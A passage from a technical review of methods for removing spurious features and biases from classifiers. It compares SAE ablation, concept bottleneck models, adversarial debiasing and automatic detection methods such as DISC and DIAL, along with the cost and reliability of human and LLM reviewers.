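SHIFT changes the activations themselves by ablating the rejected features inside the language model, and it keeps them ablated while the final layer is retrained. In the example, this would set $g$ to zero before any concept scores were computed. "Kitchen" and "stove" would then both equal $t$, and no choice of weights could recover gender. Holstege and colleagues use the same principle to prove that SPLICE and LEACE give identical predictions after refitting. Without regularisation, the information a refitted linear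 layer can use depends only on which directions have been removed from the embedding, and deleting a few of many overlapping scores may remove none.

| | SHIFT | Concept removal on ImSitu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the edit changes | Activations inside the language model | The list of scores the final layer receives |
| What stays fixed during retraining | The language model and the ablations | CLIP and its unedited embeddings |
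| What the final layer can still learn from | Activations with little gender information | Most or all of the original embedding |
| Link between gender and label in training | Perfect | 61.5% majority gender in the average activity |

The last row sharpens the contrast, because relearning gender would have helped SHIFT's classifier much more, but there was little left to relearn. Plain retraining of the post-hoc CBMs on Waterbirds resembles the ImSitu case, since the final layer could replace rejected background concepts with others that no reviewer had seen.

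Retraining fails in SHIFT too when the ablation is incomplete. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiment with SAEs cut to an eighth of their features, gender accuracy was 68.2% after ablation and 68.8% after retraining, and profession accuracy barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.0%. The formula for the four groups gives a combined accuracy on female professors and male nurses of 62.3% before retraining and 61.2% after. The 8.5-point rise in worst-group accuracy therefore came from making accuracy on these two groups more equal, and the classifier relied on gender as much as before.

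But removing the overall linear signal isn't always enough. Refitting after LEACE reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gender gap on Bias in Bios, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the embeddings overall. Gender may still have been detectable within an occupation. The tasks also matter. Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart without gender, but weak cues are more useful in ImSitu, which includes activities as similar as frying and cooking. An experiment could separate these explanations by erasing gender from the CLIP embeddings before computing the concept scores, then retraining the final layer.

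### Debiasing without choosing concepts

Tong and colleagues got better results from two methods that do not require deciding which concepts are biased. The *top-k filter* keeps the $k$ highest concept scores for each image and sets the others to zero. CLIP gives many concepts weak scores of around 0.1 to 0.25, which together can encode much of the embedding, and the filter removes most of them. With $k=30$, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a CBM whose sparsity penalty left an average of 31 contributing concepts. The filter needs no gender labels, so it might also reduce biases that nobody has labelled, although Tong and colleagues measured only gender.

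*Adversarial debiasing* does need gender labels. It works like the adversarial removal that Kumar and colleagues tested, with an adversary that tries to predict gender from the classifier's output. In the form used by Wang and colleagues, the classifier minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}},$$

where $L_{\text{adversary}}$ is the adversary's loss and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the classifier may give up to hide gender.

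| Model on ImSitu | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without training on ImSitu | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Black-box classifier on CLIP embeddings | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Black-box classifier, adversarial | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Sparse CBM, adversarial | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Top-k CBM | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Top-k CBM, adversarial | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Compared with the sparse CBM, the top-k filter lowered bias amplification by 0.35 points, about as much as removing the concepts that the language model rated most biased. The filter also raised accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas removing those concepts lowered it. Adding the adversary reduced bias amplification to 6.29%, 28% below the black-box classifier's, but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

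Tong and colleagues conclude that adversarial debiasing offers a better trade-off than removing concepts. This is clear for the top-k CBM, where the adversary reduced bias by 1.55 points and accuracy by 0.66 points. On the sparse CBM, it reduced bias by 1.32 points and accuracy by 1.45 points. That is a much larger reduction in bias than removing concepts achieved, but the accuracy lost per point of bias removed was nearly the same as for removing the 50 concepts chosen by the gender predictor.

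Wang and colleagues had reduced bias amplification on ImSitu far more with an adversary, from 20.5 to 6.6 points, while F1 fell from 40.1% to 37.9%. Blacking out people's faces had lowered bias amplification only to 19.8 points. The adversary may have had a larger effect than Tong and colleagues' method because Wang and colleagues trained the whole network against it, which let the network change its representation. Tong and colleagues trained only the final layer, so CLIP's embeddings kept whatever gender information they had.

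Adversarial training also selects concepts, though indirectly. For the activity "frying", it mostly increased the contributions of concepts clearly related to frying and reduced those of concepts that also fit other activities, such as "a kitchen timer". Some of the large changes involved concepts unrelated to frying. Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the information removed by Wang and colleagues' adversarial method on COCO came from the scene, not the person. Some of that information could be useful for the task.

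### Learned gates for toxicity classification

Toxicity classifiers have a similar problem with mentions of identity, such as a religion or sexual orientation. These mentions can lead a classifier to label a harmless comment as toxic, but they also help it recognise attacks on a group. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) tried to reduce this bias without selecting identity concepts by hand.

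The fairness experiments used small modules attached to the layers of ModernBERT, a pretrained text model. At each layer, the module turns each token's representation into 40 concept activations, then combines these into a summary of the comment. The classifier predicts toxicity and several related labels, such as insult and identity attack, from these summaries alone. Training on the task determines the concepts, and language models name them afterwards.

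To debias the classifier, Ranjbar and colleagues froze all of this and learned a multiplier, or *gate*, for each pair of label and concept:

$$z_k = b_k + \delta_k + \sum_c g_{kc}\,w_{kc}\,a_{kc}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, $a_{kc}$ is the activation of concept $c$, $w_{kc}$ is its weight and $g_{kc}$ is its gate. The original constant is $b_k$, and $\delta_k$ is a small learned correction. A gate of 1 leaves the concept's contribution unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. If a concept contributes 2 points to a toxicity score, a gate of 0.3 reduces that to 0.6. Because each label has its own gates, a concept about religion could count fully towards "identity attack" but less towards general toxicity, which a yes-or-no choice for the whole model doesn't allow.

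The gates are trained to preserve the original predictions, reduce false positives on comments that mention an identity, and make the score change less when one identity replaces another in the same comment. People must still specify which identities to protect and which substitutions should leave the score unchanged, though they don't pick the concepts.

The table shows averages over five training runs. The three ranking measures give the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

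| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 for toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Average score change when an identity is swapped | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Ranking: only the harmless comment mentions an identity | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Ranking: only the toxic comment mentions an identity | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Ranking: both comments mention an identity | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| Largest accuracy gap between groups | 0.183 | 0.160 |
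| Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.315 |

The three ranking measures suggest that the gates mainly lower the toxicity scores of comments that mention an identity. This makes harmless comments less likely to be flagged and toxic ones easier to miss, but it hardly changes how the classifier ranks these comments relative to each other. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a moderator weighs wrongly flagged comments against missed attacks. The smaller effect of swapping identities is a clearer gain, because lowering all these scores equally would not produce it.

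Ranjbar and colleagues report no fairness measures for an ordinary ModernBERT classifier, which had a slightly higher F1 (0.716), so the effect of the concept layer itself on bias is unknown. They also didn't have a person or a language model reject identity concepts in the same concept-based classifier, which would have shown whether learned gates work better than explicit selection.

Choosing concepts by name could easily have gone wrong here. In an automated audit of 100 toxicity concepts, the text that activated a concept clearly supported its name in only 62 cases. One name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", although the concept responded mostly to crude sexual language. Anyone who trusted that name would have removed the wrong concept. The gates avoid this problem because they are trained using each concept's effect on the predictions, not its name.

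## Benchmark tests of fully automatic detection and removal

The gates in the toxicity classifier adjust concepts without human review, but people still have to list the identities to protect. Some methods try to find spurious features without such a list, using statistical patterns in the data, another model that inspects the classifier, or a few dozen labelled images. Images and class labels alone aren't enough to identify which features are spurious, so each method also needs an assumption about how spurious features behave.

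### Concepts whose influence changes between clusters

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, assume that a spurious concept matters in some parts of the data but not in others. Cats lie on beds in some photographs and sit on desks in others, but they have the shape of a cat in all of them. Their method, DISC, uses a bank of 224 concepts with 200 generated images for each. It first divides each class into clusters, based on the embeddings and predictions of an ordinary classifier. Then it repeats four steps during training:

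1. Combine one cluster from each class into an *environment*, with a new random pairing each time.
2. For each environment $j$, compute the gradient $M_j$, which describes how training on that environment alone would change the final layer.
3. Measure how strongly each gradient points along the concept's vector $v_i$ for the class $y'$ most associated with the concept. The variance across environments is the concept's *sensitivity*:

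$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\big[(v_i\cdot M_j^{\top})_{y'}\big].$$

4. Blend images of the most sensitive concepts into training images of the other classes.

Suppose "bed" scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for cats in three environments, while "pointed ears" scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45. The scores for "bed" vary more (a variance of 0.127, against 0.002 for "pointed ears"), so DISC treats "bed" as spurious. It then blends beds into photographs of dogs, and the classifier stops using beds as evidence for cats.

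On MetaShift, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5%. The best competing method, GroupDRO by Sagawa and colleagues, reached 66.0%. GroupDRO uses group labels to focus training on the group with the highest loss. On the ISIC skin lesions, DISC raised AUROC from 36.4% to 55.1%, which is only a little above chance.

DISC doesn't need the exact spurious concept in its concept bank. When Wu and colleagues deleted "bed" and "sofa" from the bank, DISC selected "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

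This flexibility also makes the chosen concepts harder to interpret. On ISIC, the three most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which Wu and colleagues match with artefacts such as gel bubbles, rulers and ink. But dermatologists also look for dots and streaks in a lesion, and Enouen and Galhotra listed both as diagnostic concepts for ISIC. DISC may therefore have removed some of the diagnostic evidence when it suppressed "dotted". "Dotted" had by far the highest sensitivity, although rulers are much more strongly associated with the diagnosis than gel bubbles are. This would make sense if "dotted" also responded to dots in the lesions, but nobody tested that.

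The assumption can fail in ordinary photographs too. If whiskers are visible only in close-ups, their influence varies between clusters, and DISC could teach the classifier to ignore them.

Wu and colleagues also tried computing the sensitivities once, before training, and keeping them fixed. On ISIC and a satellite image dataset, this did worse than blending in random concepts. The model stopped relying on the first concepts but could rely more on others, much as CBMs do after plain retraining.

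### Images that lie near the wrong class

*Let Samples Speak* works without named concepts. It finds mismatched images by their position among the embeddings. In its simplified model of the data, an image has the coordinates $(Ba, y)$, where $y$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, $a$ is +1 for water and −1 for land, and $B$ is the strength of the background. If the background matches the bird with probability $\rho$, mismatched images lie closer to the centre of the other class than to their own when

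$$(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, this requires $B$ above 1.05. With $B = 1.5$, the waterbirds are centred on (1.35, 1) and the landbirds on (−1.35, −1). A waterbird on land, at (−1.5, 1), has a squared distance of 8.1 from the waterbird centre but 4.0 from the landbird centre, so the method separates it from the waterbirds on water, which are at (1.5, 1).

Averaging these two groups with equal weight gives (0, 1), which still identifies a waterbird but contains no information about the background. The method then learns to rescale each coordinate so that images move towards their class average, which shrinks the background coordinate to zero. Finally, it trains a new classifier on a balanced sample of the two groups.

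The grouping is essential. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with the groups the method had found but only 74.0% with random ones.

However, the method treats any feature as spurious if it separates stray images from the rest of their class. Suppose the bird is the stronger feature and 5% of the labels are wrong. Landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds lie close to the other landbirds, so the method would treat them as mismatched images. Averaging them with the real waterbirds would set the bird coordinate to zero, removing the feature that defines the task.

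*Let Samples Speak* notes that a more common assumption, that simple features are spurious, fails on coloured digits when the task is to name the colour. In a similar test of the paper's own rule on CelebA, gender was made the label and hair colour the spurious feature. The method still raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4%, although average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. The paper acknowledges that its own assumption may not hold when the bias is weak.

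### Removing a subspace from CLIP embeddings

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, edit embeddings from CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". Their method, DIAL, needs no labelled images, but a person has to name the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female". It then takes three steps:

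1. Find suspicious images. An image is suspicious if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of the class CLIP predicted for it, or if the predictions for its nearest neighbours disagree with its own.
2. Let CLIP sort the images by whether they show the attribute, and score each SAE feature. The score is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, multiplied by the feature's similarity to the attribute's text embedding. Keep the highest-scoring features.
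3. Remove the subspace that these features span from the suspicious images' embeddings:

$$\hat e_{\text{clean}} = \hat e - \lambda\, QQ^{\top}\hat e.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the embedding, the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove.

Projection removes more than the selected features. Suppose the spurious direction is $(1, 0)$, a task feature has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\lambda$ is 0.9, as on Waterbirds. Projection changes an embedding that contains only the task feature to $(0.06, 0.8)$, and its signal along the task direction falls from 1 to 0.68. Ablating the spurious feature would leave this embedding unchanged. But projection also weakens spurious features that the selector missed, and in Yalavarthi and colleagues' experiments it worked better than ablation.

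The results depended heavily on the type of SAE. On chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3% with the standard SAE but fell to 20.7% with another type. The gain may have been only one image and the loss seven, since these figures fit a group of 29 images. Average accuracy with the second SAE also fell, from 61.8% to 46.5%, so the edit evidently removed information needed for the diagnosis. On Waterbirds, three types of SAE gave worst-group accuracies of 41.5%, 56.0% and 68.7%.

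A second version, DIAL+, also finds the spurious features by itself. It zeroes each SAE feature in turn and records whether CLIP's prediction changes. If zeroing a feature often changes the predictions for suspicious images, DIAL+ treats that feature as spurious.

This rule can pick out the wrong feature. For example, suppose CLIP correctly classifies a waterbird on land because of its beak. The land background may place the image closer to the centre of the landbirds, which makes the image suspicious. Zeroing the beak feature then changes the prediction to "landbird", which DIAL+ counts as evidence that the beak feature is spurious. If there are enough images like this, DIAL+ will remove the beak feature and leave the background.

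It is unclear whether this happened in practice. With a smaller CLIP model on Waterbirds, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 41.4% to 52.8%, but DIAL+ raised it only to 42.3%. DIAL+ left average accuracy unchanged, so its edits may have had little effect at all.

### Labelling a few images

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues ask people to label images instead of judging concepts. They train an SAE on the activations just before the final layer and correlate each SAE feature with the presence of the spurious feature in the labelled images. Then they zero out the 1% of SAE features with the highest correlations, without retraining the classifier.

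The labelled images can all come from one class, such as 25 waterbirds on water and 25 on land. Every image then shows a waterbird, so a feature that is equally active on all waterbirds doesn't correlate with the background. In SHIFT's skewed biographies, profession varies with gender, so a gender probe trained on them can also pick up features for profession. Using a single class still requires someone to find 25 waterbirds on land, which are rare.

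The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group. The last column is for a standard alternative that uses the same labels to retrain the final layer on balanced groups.

| | Unedited | SAE features zeroed, 50 labels from one class | SAE features zeroed, 100 labels from both classes | Final layer retrained, 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
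| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |

The SAE method did better in three of the four cases, though its advantage shrank with more labels. With 200 labels per group on ISIC, retraining ResNet-50's final layer reached 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for the SAE method. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, retraining was better at every number of labels. The SAE may separate birds from backgrounds less cleanly in AlexNet, in which case better labels would not help much.

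For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed nearly constant until Ahsan and colleagues had zeroed more than 70% of the SAE features, so the exact number is easy to choose. On the SCR benchmark, however, removing too many features undid part of the benefit. Ahsan and colleagues did not report a control that zeroes random features, which would show how much of the gain depends on the correlations.

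### Models that inspect the classifier

A developer can use a model that already recognizes dogs and backgrounds instead of relying on statistics. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on a network's neurons. Unlike the LLM judges that read a fixed set of passages for each SAE feature, MAIA can create images to test hypotheses about a neuron.

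The test of spurious features used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training set, each breed appears with a particular background, such as snow or jungle, and the test set scrambles these pairings. Rott Shaham and colleagues asked MAIA to find final-layer neurons that predict a single breed whatever the background, so the agent chooses which neurons to keep rather than which to remove.

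An agent that can generate images can produce its own disambiguating data. It could test a neuron on images of the same breed in snow and on a beach, even if the training data contained only one of these settings. This works only if the generated images affect the network as real ones do and the agent understands which differences matter. The researchers supplied part of that understanding by asking MAIA to look for neurons unaffected by spurious features.

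*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* has GPT-4o correct a classifier's weights directly, but a person had to label all the concepts first. The case study covered the first ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the classifier mistook an electric ray for a stingray, GPT-4o proposed raising the contribution of "blue dotted ray skin" to the electric ray's score by 0.3, which means raising the weight from 0.36 to about 0.48.

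GPT-4o's changes were often too strong and caused errors on images that the classifier had got right. The researchers therefore scaled each change down, using the test set to find the best strength, so the result is an upper limit. When they used the training set instead, the edit always corrected the original mistake but sometimes caused new ones. The experiment didn't test spurious correlations, but it suggests that a model can identify a relevant concept and still misjudge how much to change its weight.

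Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptScope*, sort SAE concepts into three types without removing them from a classifier. For a sea turtle, the shell is a *target* concept, forest is a *context* concept, and beach is a *bias* concept because about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches. To find the target concepts, they hide the parts of an image where a concept is active, then hide everything else, and measure how well each version still matches the class name according to CLIP. With $P$ for that match, the two scores for a concept are

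$$N = \frac{P(\text{whole image})}{P(\text{concept hidden})}, \qquad S = \frac{P(\text{only the concept})}{P(\text{whole image})},$$

averaged over the images in the class.

Suppose a turtle photograph has a match of 0.30. Hiding the shell lowers it to 0.20, and the shell alone gets 0.27, so $N$ is 1.5, $S$ is 0.9 and their average is 1.2. If hiding the beach gives 0.29 and the beach alone gets 0.15, the average is 0.77. ConceptScope labels concepts with unusually high averages as targets. It labels a remaining concept as a bias if its mean activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above that of the other non-target concepts.

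GPT-4o writes descriptions of the concepts, but they don't affect the sorting. CLIP does the sorting, and it has biases of its own. If CLIP associates turtles with beaches strongly enough, it can wrongly classify "beach" as a target concept.

The rule for bias concepts also uses data from only one class at a time. If grass is common in photographs of both cats and dogs, it can count as a bias for both, even though it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. A developer who removed every bias concept automatically would therefore make some unnecessary edits. Choi and colleagues present ConceptScope as a tool for auditing datasets, where such false alarms matter less.

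### How much the methods were told

Methods described as automatic often receive some information about the spurious feature. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after each edit. The starting classifiers differ, so the final accuracies can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Information about the spurious feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DISC | 63.7% → 88.7% | Not tested | Group labels, to give rare groups more weight |
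| *Let Samples Speak* | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% | None |
| DIAL, larger CLIP model | 31.9% → 68.7% | 73.4% → 85.2% | Its name |
| DIAL+, larger CLIP model | 31.9% → 69.2% | 73.4% → 85.2% | None |
| Zeroed SAE features, ResNet-50 | 67.9% → 81.8% | Not tested | Labels for 50 images |
| GroupDRO | 72.6% → 91.4% | 47.2% → 88.9% | Labels for every image |

DISC used group labels only on Waterbirds. Giving more weight to rare groups alone reached 76.2% there, so about half of the 25-point gain may come from the labels. For each dataset, Wu and colleagues also chose which categories of concepts DISC could use, to avoid unrealistic blended images. This is a form of human selection, though much quicker than reviewing every concept.

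The method in *Let Samples Speak* needs no group labels, but it learns its transformation from validation images. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images have mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5% of the training images. If a developer's validation data were as skewed as the training data, the method would have far fewer mismatched images to learn from.

DIAL chooses its settings without labels by searching for edits that leave the embeddings equally similar to two opposing attributes, such as "male" and "female". However, someone has to choose the range of settings to search, because it varies with the dataset and the CLIP model.

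Tuning can change a result substantially. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a first model, then trains again with more weight on the images that model got wrong. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as a method without group labels and reports its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, but the tuning probably used group-labelled validation data.

Enouen and Galhotra tested JTT without that help, tuning it on average validation accuracy. They did the same with LfF, which Lin and colleagues had tried on coloured digits. For both tests, they trained PIP-Net, the part-prototype network that the six students had edited. The table compares worst-group accuracies in percent.

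| PIP-Net | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 |
| LfF | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 |
| Students' choices, removal alone | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Students' choices, reweighting without augmentation | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| Students' choices, CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

JTT did not improve results, while LfF did about as well as removing the concepts that the students had rejected. CBDebug did better than LfF by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, but the MetaShift difference is well within the spread.

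LfF is most comparable to CBDebug's reweighting without augmentation, because both change how much each image counts. LfF bases the weights on a biased model's errors, while CBDebug bases them on the students' choices, and their results were almost the same. CBDebug did better than LfF only when it also pasted patches of the rejected concepts into training images. LfF can't do this by itself, because it finds difficult images without identifying the concept that makes them difficult.

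## Measurements of the selectors: time, money, agreement and bias

With CBDebug, the students' and GPT-3.5-turbo's choices led to similar accuracy. When human and automated selection are this close, which one to use depends on how much time and money each takes and what kinds of mistakes each makes.

### Time and money

Reviewing text concepts is quick if each needs only one judgement, such as whether it is related to gender. At the pace of the participants in the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, one person could review the 1,976 candidates for ImSitu this way in about 1.9 hours. Relevance is harder to judge because it depends on the activity. A kitchen, for example, is relevant to cooking but not to phoning. Checking every concept against all 200 activities would take 395,200 judgements, or about 376 hours at the same pace. Checking only the ten highest-weighted concepts for each activity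 would also take about 1.9 hours, but it would leave out most of the concepts that the classifier uses.

SAE features take longer to review because they have no names, so a reviewer has to work out what each one responds to. The sample passages in the prompt that Karvonen and colleagues wrote for their LLM judge are about 90 words long, so a person who reads 240 words a minute needs about two minutes to read five. At five passages per feature, the 67 features in SHIFT would take a little over two hours, and the 65,536 features in the SAE of Wu, Yu and colleagues would take about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. These estimates are rough, because someone who looks only at the highlighted words would be faster, while a subtle feature may need more than five passages.

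Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, divided the work among crowd workers. They showed each worker six images, three from each of two classes, that strongly activated the same feature of an image classifier. The worker decided whether the images shared a pattern, described it in a few words, and said for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Each task went to five people, who were paid $0.07 each, so 1,000 tasks cost $350 before the platform's fees. A worker had to finish a task in 35 seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Wong and colleagues discarded some answers, such as those from workers who left more than 80% of their tasks blank, so a usable answer cost more than $0.07.

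The cost of a full review depends more on the number of features per class than on the price per task. In the original classifier, each of the 1,000 classes could use 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues retrained the final layer so that each class used only about 20, which slightly reduced accuracy. Since one task covers a feature in two classes, a full review at their prices would cost about $3,500 for the sparse version and $358,000 for the original.

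Reading a few features from the original layer is a poor substitute for using a sparse layer. In another experiment, workers saw five features that a model used for an unnamed class and chose which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer but only 35.6% with the original, barely better than guessing (33.3%).

### Human work inside automated pipelines

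Automated selection also takes human work, most of it before the language model receives any concepts. For CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra edited the list of candidate concepts by hand. For MetaShift, they removed "cat" and "dog" from the general list because these are the class names, and they removed background concepts from lists that GPT-4o had generated. For ISIC, they kept only the texture concepts from the general list. They had therefore rejected some spurious concepts before the students or GPT-3.5-turbo made any choices.

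Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples to refine their judge's prompt, which also needed a written definition for each score from 0 to 4 and four worked examples. SHIFT's list for Pythia has only slightly more than 60 features, so selecting by hand would have been about as quick for a single classifier. The judge saves labour only when it reviews many classifiers or SAEs.

Training the SAEs takes additional processor time. The training runs in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making SAE features less redundant, took a total of 300 hours on an H800, a data-centre processor. A person who trims SAE features needs the SAE as much as an automated selector does, so this time doesn't favour either one. Methods that need no SAE, such as deleting gendered words from biographies, avoid it.

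Some automated methods only postpone the human work. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds concept bottleneck models with names chosen by an AI agent, and its experiments did not require a human to check those names. However, the paper recommends human review before anyone uses such a model for consequential decisions. It also warns that the bottleneck may reproduce an existing classifier's shortcuts because it learns to imitate that classifier.

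### Agreement between reviewers

The percentage of concepts on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. If each rejects a random 10% of the concepts, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both keep nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random reviewers have a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 91% of the concepts, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

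Enouen and Galhotra report agreement only as percentages. Pairs of students who reviewed the same PIP-Net model agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. For the text concepts of the post-hoc CBM, they agreed 51.4% and 44.8% of the time.

The last figure is strangely low, because two people who reject the same share of concepts at random agree at least half the time, and the students did reject similar numbers. The percentages may instead measure overlap, meaning the concepts that both students rejected as a share of those that at least one rejected, though Enouen and Galhotra give no formula. If so, the students may have agreed more than the figures suggest. The same overlap can also give different values of kappa. With 20 concepts, the overlap is 43% both when each student rejects ten and they have six in common, and when each rejects five and they have three in common,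 but kappa is 0.2 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

The instructions probably explain part of the gap between patches and text. For the patches, students marked concepts that did not focus on the correct object, which they could check by looking. Text concepts were harder because students had to judge relevance from a name alone. For example, "Whiteness", from the general list, could describe a gull or a snowy field.

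Other studies report kappa or a similar statistic. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people used written definitions to decide whether short texts showed ambition or envy. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who knew SAEs rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were and assigned each feature a category called a relation label. Karvonen and colleagues compared their LLM judge with their own labels. The kappa in the last row of the table is calculated from the counts in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, where Qwen and three psychologists reviewed the same SAE features.

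| What the reviewers judged | Who was compared | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How plausible a feature's description is | Two researchers | 0.84 |
| Whether a text shows ambition or envy | Four people | 0.75 |
| Which relation label fits a feature | Two researchers | 0.58 |
| Whether a feature is related to a profession | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and researchers | 0.58 |
| Whether a feature is related to gender | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and researchers | 0.44 |
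| Whether a feature is suitable for steering behaviour | Qwen and psychologists | 0.31 |

Agreement is highest when reviewers describe what they are shown and lowest when they decide what a feature is useful for. This fits the students' results, but the table's rows aren't all directly comparable. The top three compare people with each other, the others compare people with language models, and the studies use different versions of kappa.

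Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge misses related features or wrongly adds unrelated ones. Suppose 20 of 60 features are related to a profession. A judge that finds only ten of them and wrongly adds none has a kappa of 0.57. A judge that finds 14 and wrongly adds five has a kappa of 0.58. The judge that Karvonen and colleagues used tended to miss related features. When the aim is to keep profession, each miss can remove a feature that the classifier needs. The kappas may also be too high, because Karvonen and colleagues apparently measured them on the same 60 examples they had used to revise the prompt.

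### How far to trust automatic descriptions

Many pipelines have a language model describe each SAE feature before anyone judges its relevance. To score a description, a second model uses it to predict which passages activate the feature. Jin and colleagues had three people and GPT-5-mini make these predictions for 30 features, and the people's predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time.

However, the scores that people and GPT-5-mini gave to individual features correlated at only 0.74 on average, and at 0.63 for one person. Both results can be true because most predictions are easy. If a feature responds to round shapes, almost anyone can tell that it will be active on "circular" and not on a passage about mortgages. Most features therefore get high scores, and a few disagreements can change their order.

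Experts can also use such descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, and in all three errors, the feature was active but judged inactive. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts would probably have done worse on typical ones.

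*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text collection, the random sample of passages, the describing model and the wording together affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For one score on a small Pythia model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The average scores hardly changed, so looking only at averages would hide the problem. If a pipeline passes only the best-described features to a reviewer, a different random sample could therefore produce a very different list.

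A high score doesn't prove that the description was useful. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a language model sees a description and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. In stored results for GPT-2, passages that did not activate the described feature had an average of 3.6 marks, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in non-activating passages, got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage) of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

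Chen did not find that these models were exploiting the marks. One model's scores stayed about the same after Chen removed the clue, and the results don't show that published rankings of features are wrong. In a test on ordinary passages without such clues, another model predicted how active each feature would be. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled. The descriptions therefore carry information, but a score of 84% is a poor measure of how much.

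All these tests measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A selector also has to decide whether the feature belongs to the task, and an accurate description isn't enough for that. Two reviewers can agree that a feature responds to nursing words and still disagree about whether a hiring tool should use it.

### Signals that reviewers were not told about

In most studies of human selection, including the post-hoc CBM and CBDebug studies, participants are told to look for something suspicious. A developer inspecting a model in practice may have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong with it.

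Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how a warning about possible spurious signals affects people's ratings of classifiers. They warned a randomly chosen group of their 200 participants and did not warn the rest. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants examined dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for use. They saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: highlights of important pixels, lists of influential training images, or measures of how strongly a prediction depended on named concepts.

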